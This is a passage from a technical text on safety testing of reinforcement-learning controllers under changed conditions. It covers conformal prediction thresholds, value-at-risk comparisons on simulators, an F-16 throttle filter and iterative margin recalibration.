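They used 2,964 pairs to show, with a one-in-a-million chance of error, that at most 1% of new pairs would need a larger margin. The argument for the worst of n runs in the section on confidence bounds gives the same guarantee with only 1,375 pairs. The drawback is that the margin applies to only one requirement, whereas D applies to every requirement on the same states.

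### The underwater vehicle

The ranking held up better in the second study by Cleaveland and colleagues. An underwater vehicle follows a pipeline and has to return promptly whenever it gets too close or too far away. The researchers trained four controllers on a simple model, each with a different safe range in its reward, and ran them 5,000 times on that model and 300 times on a detailed physics simulator:

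| Safe range in training | VaR, simple model | VaR, physics simulator | CVaR, simple model | CVaR, physics simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10.1 | −7.9 | −7.0 | −4.4 |
| 15 | −1.9 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 13.1 |
| 30 | −8.3 | −6.0 | −5.3 | 8.8 |
| 50 | −10.1 | −8.4 | −7.4 | −5.5 |

The order by conditional value-at-risk was the same on both, and by value-at-risk only the two best controllers changed places. (As explained earlier, the values-at-risk from 300 runs are best read as estimates.)

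Safety verdicts can change between test conditions even when the ranking of controllers stays the same. The controller with range 30 looked safe by both measures on the simple model, but the tail of its results was clearly unsafe on the physics simulator. The worst-case transfer bounds on the value-at-risk were all positive, from 10.4 to 39.4, which was too high to establish that any controller was safe, even the three with negative measured values.

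### Widening a conformal threshold

Conformal prediction needs no physical link between two systems, but it requires new runs to be exchangeable with the calibration runs. If conditions change, the tester can assume a limit on the size of the change and raise the threshold to account for it.

One measure of the change is the total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. If this distance is at most 0.05, a threshold that covers 95% of losses in the old conditions covers at least 90% in the new ones. With 300 calibration runs, the tester therefore sets the threshold at the 286th-lowest loss instead of the 271st. The 90% guarantee then holds even if 5% of runs are on a new kind of floor, however badly the cart behaves on it. If the assumed limit on the distance reaches 0.1, no finite threshold can guarantee 90%.

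The guarantee is valid only if the limit is correct. If the new floor turns up in 12% of runs, coverage could be as low as 83%, and the calibration runs would not show it. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, object that methods of this kind require exact knowledge of the possible changes. The tester can estimate the change from runs in the new conditions, but 50 such runs determine the distribution of losses only to within 0.19, with 95% confidence, which is too imprecise to confirm that the change is as small as 0.05.

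Widening helps when the limit is right. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) describes an experiment in which a neural network predicts the next five steps of a run, and conformal prediction turns the predicted STL robustness into a lower bound on the true robustness. After conditions changed, only the widened version reached the 80% coverage target.

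The tester can also reweight the old runs instead of assuming a limit. In *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) weight each run by an estimate of how much more or less likely it is in the new conditions. They do this for formulas learned from data, and use a small set of runs from the new conditions. As in importance sampling, errors in the weights weaken the result, and reweighting cannot account for conditions that never occurred in the old runs.

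Adaptive conformal inference requires no assumption about the change. It corrects its error allowance α′ after each prediction:

new α′ = α′ + γ(α − e)

where α is the target error rate, γ is a step size, and e is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. With a target of 5%, one error lowers the allowance by as much as 19 correct predictions raise it, so the long-run error rate settles at one in 20. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, point out that the correction is the same after a near miss and a disaster. Their version makes a larger correction after an error that coincides with a more severe violation. Both versions control only long-run averages, which is little comfort if the first error destroys the machine.

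### A conformal filter for an F-16 throttle

In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) trained a controller to hold a simulated F-16 at a target airspeed by adjusting the throttle. In normal conditions, the STL rule requires the airspeed to stay within 5% of the target for the last 10 seconds of a 60-second run.

They compared the controller alone with two filters. One only limits how fast the throttle can change. The other predicts the airspeed, surrounds the prediction with a conformal interval and looks for a throttle setting that meets the rule even at the worst point of the interval. Each figure comes from 20 runs:

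| Conditions | Allowed error, final period | Controller alone | Rate limit | Conformal filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5%, 10 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mild stress | 4%, 8 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate stress | 3%, 6 s | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Strong stress | 2%, 5 s | 60% | 75% | 95% |

Under strong stress, the simulator used a different aerodynamic model, limited the throttle, added noise and delay, and changed the target speed mid-run. The conformal filter clearly beat the unfiltered controller under these conditions. Its lead over the simple rate limit is less certain, because a lead at least this large would arise by chance in about 9% of such tests if the two were equally good. Both filters had a mean robustness of 0.017. The rule became stricter as the conditions became harder, so the table does not show how much of the decline came from each change.

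The experiment does not support Beirami and Islam's claim of a strong probabilistic guarantee under changed conditions. They calibrated the interval on normal runs and made widening it for other conditions optional. They also allowed a 30% error rate per step. The filter looks six steps ahead, so if errors were independent, all six intervals would hold only 12% of the time. The improvement is therefore an experimental result from 20 runs. One of those runs failed, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure probability at 22%.

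### When the filter changes the runs

The calibration runs came from the controller without its safety filter, as with Taghieh and Park's power grid, so the prediction errors may be larger once the filter acts. Recalibrating on runs made with the filter changes the filter, which changes the runs again.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues construct an example in which a model error bound measured under one controller fails under another. The model predicts that positive commands raise a machine's position x, but they actually lower it. The machine is safe as long as x stays at or above zero. The calibration controller always gives the command −0.3, which raises x, so every run is safe. The model's error stays below 1.34 in 90% of these runs. A barrier filter with a safety margin of 1.34 then gives strongly positive commands to keep x up. These lower x instead, and in every run the model's error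 exceeds 1.34 and the machine becomes unsafe.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, propose a way to update a controller without losing the guarantee. They treat a vehicle among people or other vehicles whose movements depend on what it does:

1. Start with a margin r that is known to be safe, and run the resulting controller many times.
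2. Find the conformal threshold q for the prediction errors in those runs.
3. Set the next margin to q plus the most that the planned change of controller could add to the errors.

The last amount depends on the new controller, which depends on the new margin. If changing the margin by 1 m can change the errors by at most κ metres, with κ below 1, the smallest safe choice has a simple formula. When q is no larger than r, it is

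new r = (q + κr)/(1 + κ)

In a simulation with six quadcopters, the margin r started at 8 m, q was 1.31 m and κ was 0.6. The next margin was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 m, and after five updates it was about 1 m. The researchers prove that the margin settles if κ is below ⅓. It also settled in this simulation, even though κ was above that limit.

The other experiment, with a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, shows the danger of leaving out the extra term. While the margin is wide, the car keeps its distance and the pedestrian hardly reacts, so the measured threshold is small. The next plan takes the car closer, and the pedestrian moves further than the threshold allows. With simple recalibration, the share of runs in which the pedestrian stayed within the predicted region dropped almost to zero in the early updates, whereas with the extra term it stayed at the 90% target.

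The 2026 paper by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues applies the method to barrier filters. In a maze with 17 obstacles, the prediction errors stayed within the margin in 67% of runs after a single calibration, 87% with simple recalibration and 99.8% with the extra term. All three filters prevented every collision, so the experiment shows better coverage but no gain in safety. The new margin was probably wider than necessary, since the target was only 90%.

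The methods in both papers need a reliable limit on how much changing the controller affects the errors. In the 2026 paper, the theoretical limit grows exponentially with the length of the run, so in practice the tester may have to estimate the limit from data. The confidence level also applies to each update separately, so a guarantee that covers 20 updates together requires dividing the allowed probability of error among them.

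### Which conditions to vary and when to test again

Sensor faults and delays should be tested early because they change the controller's input at every step. CORE-RL's noise tests and the racing car tests both suggest that the sensor is a weak spot. In some runs, a fault should last throughout, as the dropped rays did, because independent noise at each step tends to average out. The tester should next vary friction, braking strength, the layout of obstacles and the behaviour of other people or vehicles. The requirement should stay fixed while the conditions change, and the tester should report each condition separately before trying combinations. One set of conditions should stay unused until the controller is final.

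Recordings from real sensors are worth collecting before any risky run. The tester can feed them to the controller and compare its commands with those it gives in simulation, as in the racing-car study. The controller does not have to operate the machine for this comparison.

Real runs are needed when plausible simulators rank the controllers differently, or when a simulated margin is smaller than the likely modelling error. Even one real run can reveal an inaccurate simulator. If the simulator were accurate, a real run would have at most a 0.33% chance of scoring below all of 300 simulated runs. Real runs that match the simulation are weaker evidence. It takes 59 real runs, all safe, to show with 95% confidence that the violation probability in those real conditions is below 5%.

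A changed controller needs fresh runs whenever the change could alter its commands. Such changes include retraining, a new filter, a different safety margin and slower hardware. For a small change, the tester can sometimes reuse old runs by feeding their recorded measurements to the new controller. If it gives exactly the same command at every step, the run would have unfolded in the same way and counts as a run of the new controller. If any command differs, the outcome is unknown, and the tester can count the run as a violation. If 297 of 300 safe runs match, the 95% upper bound on the violation probability is 2.56%, the same as for three violations in 300 runs. Reusing runs this way requires that the controller is deterministic and that nobody used those runs to design the change. Retraining usually alters the commands in almost every run, so a retrained controller needs a complete new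 test.
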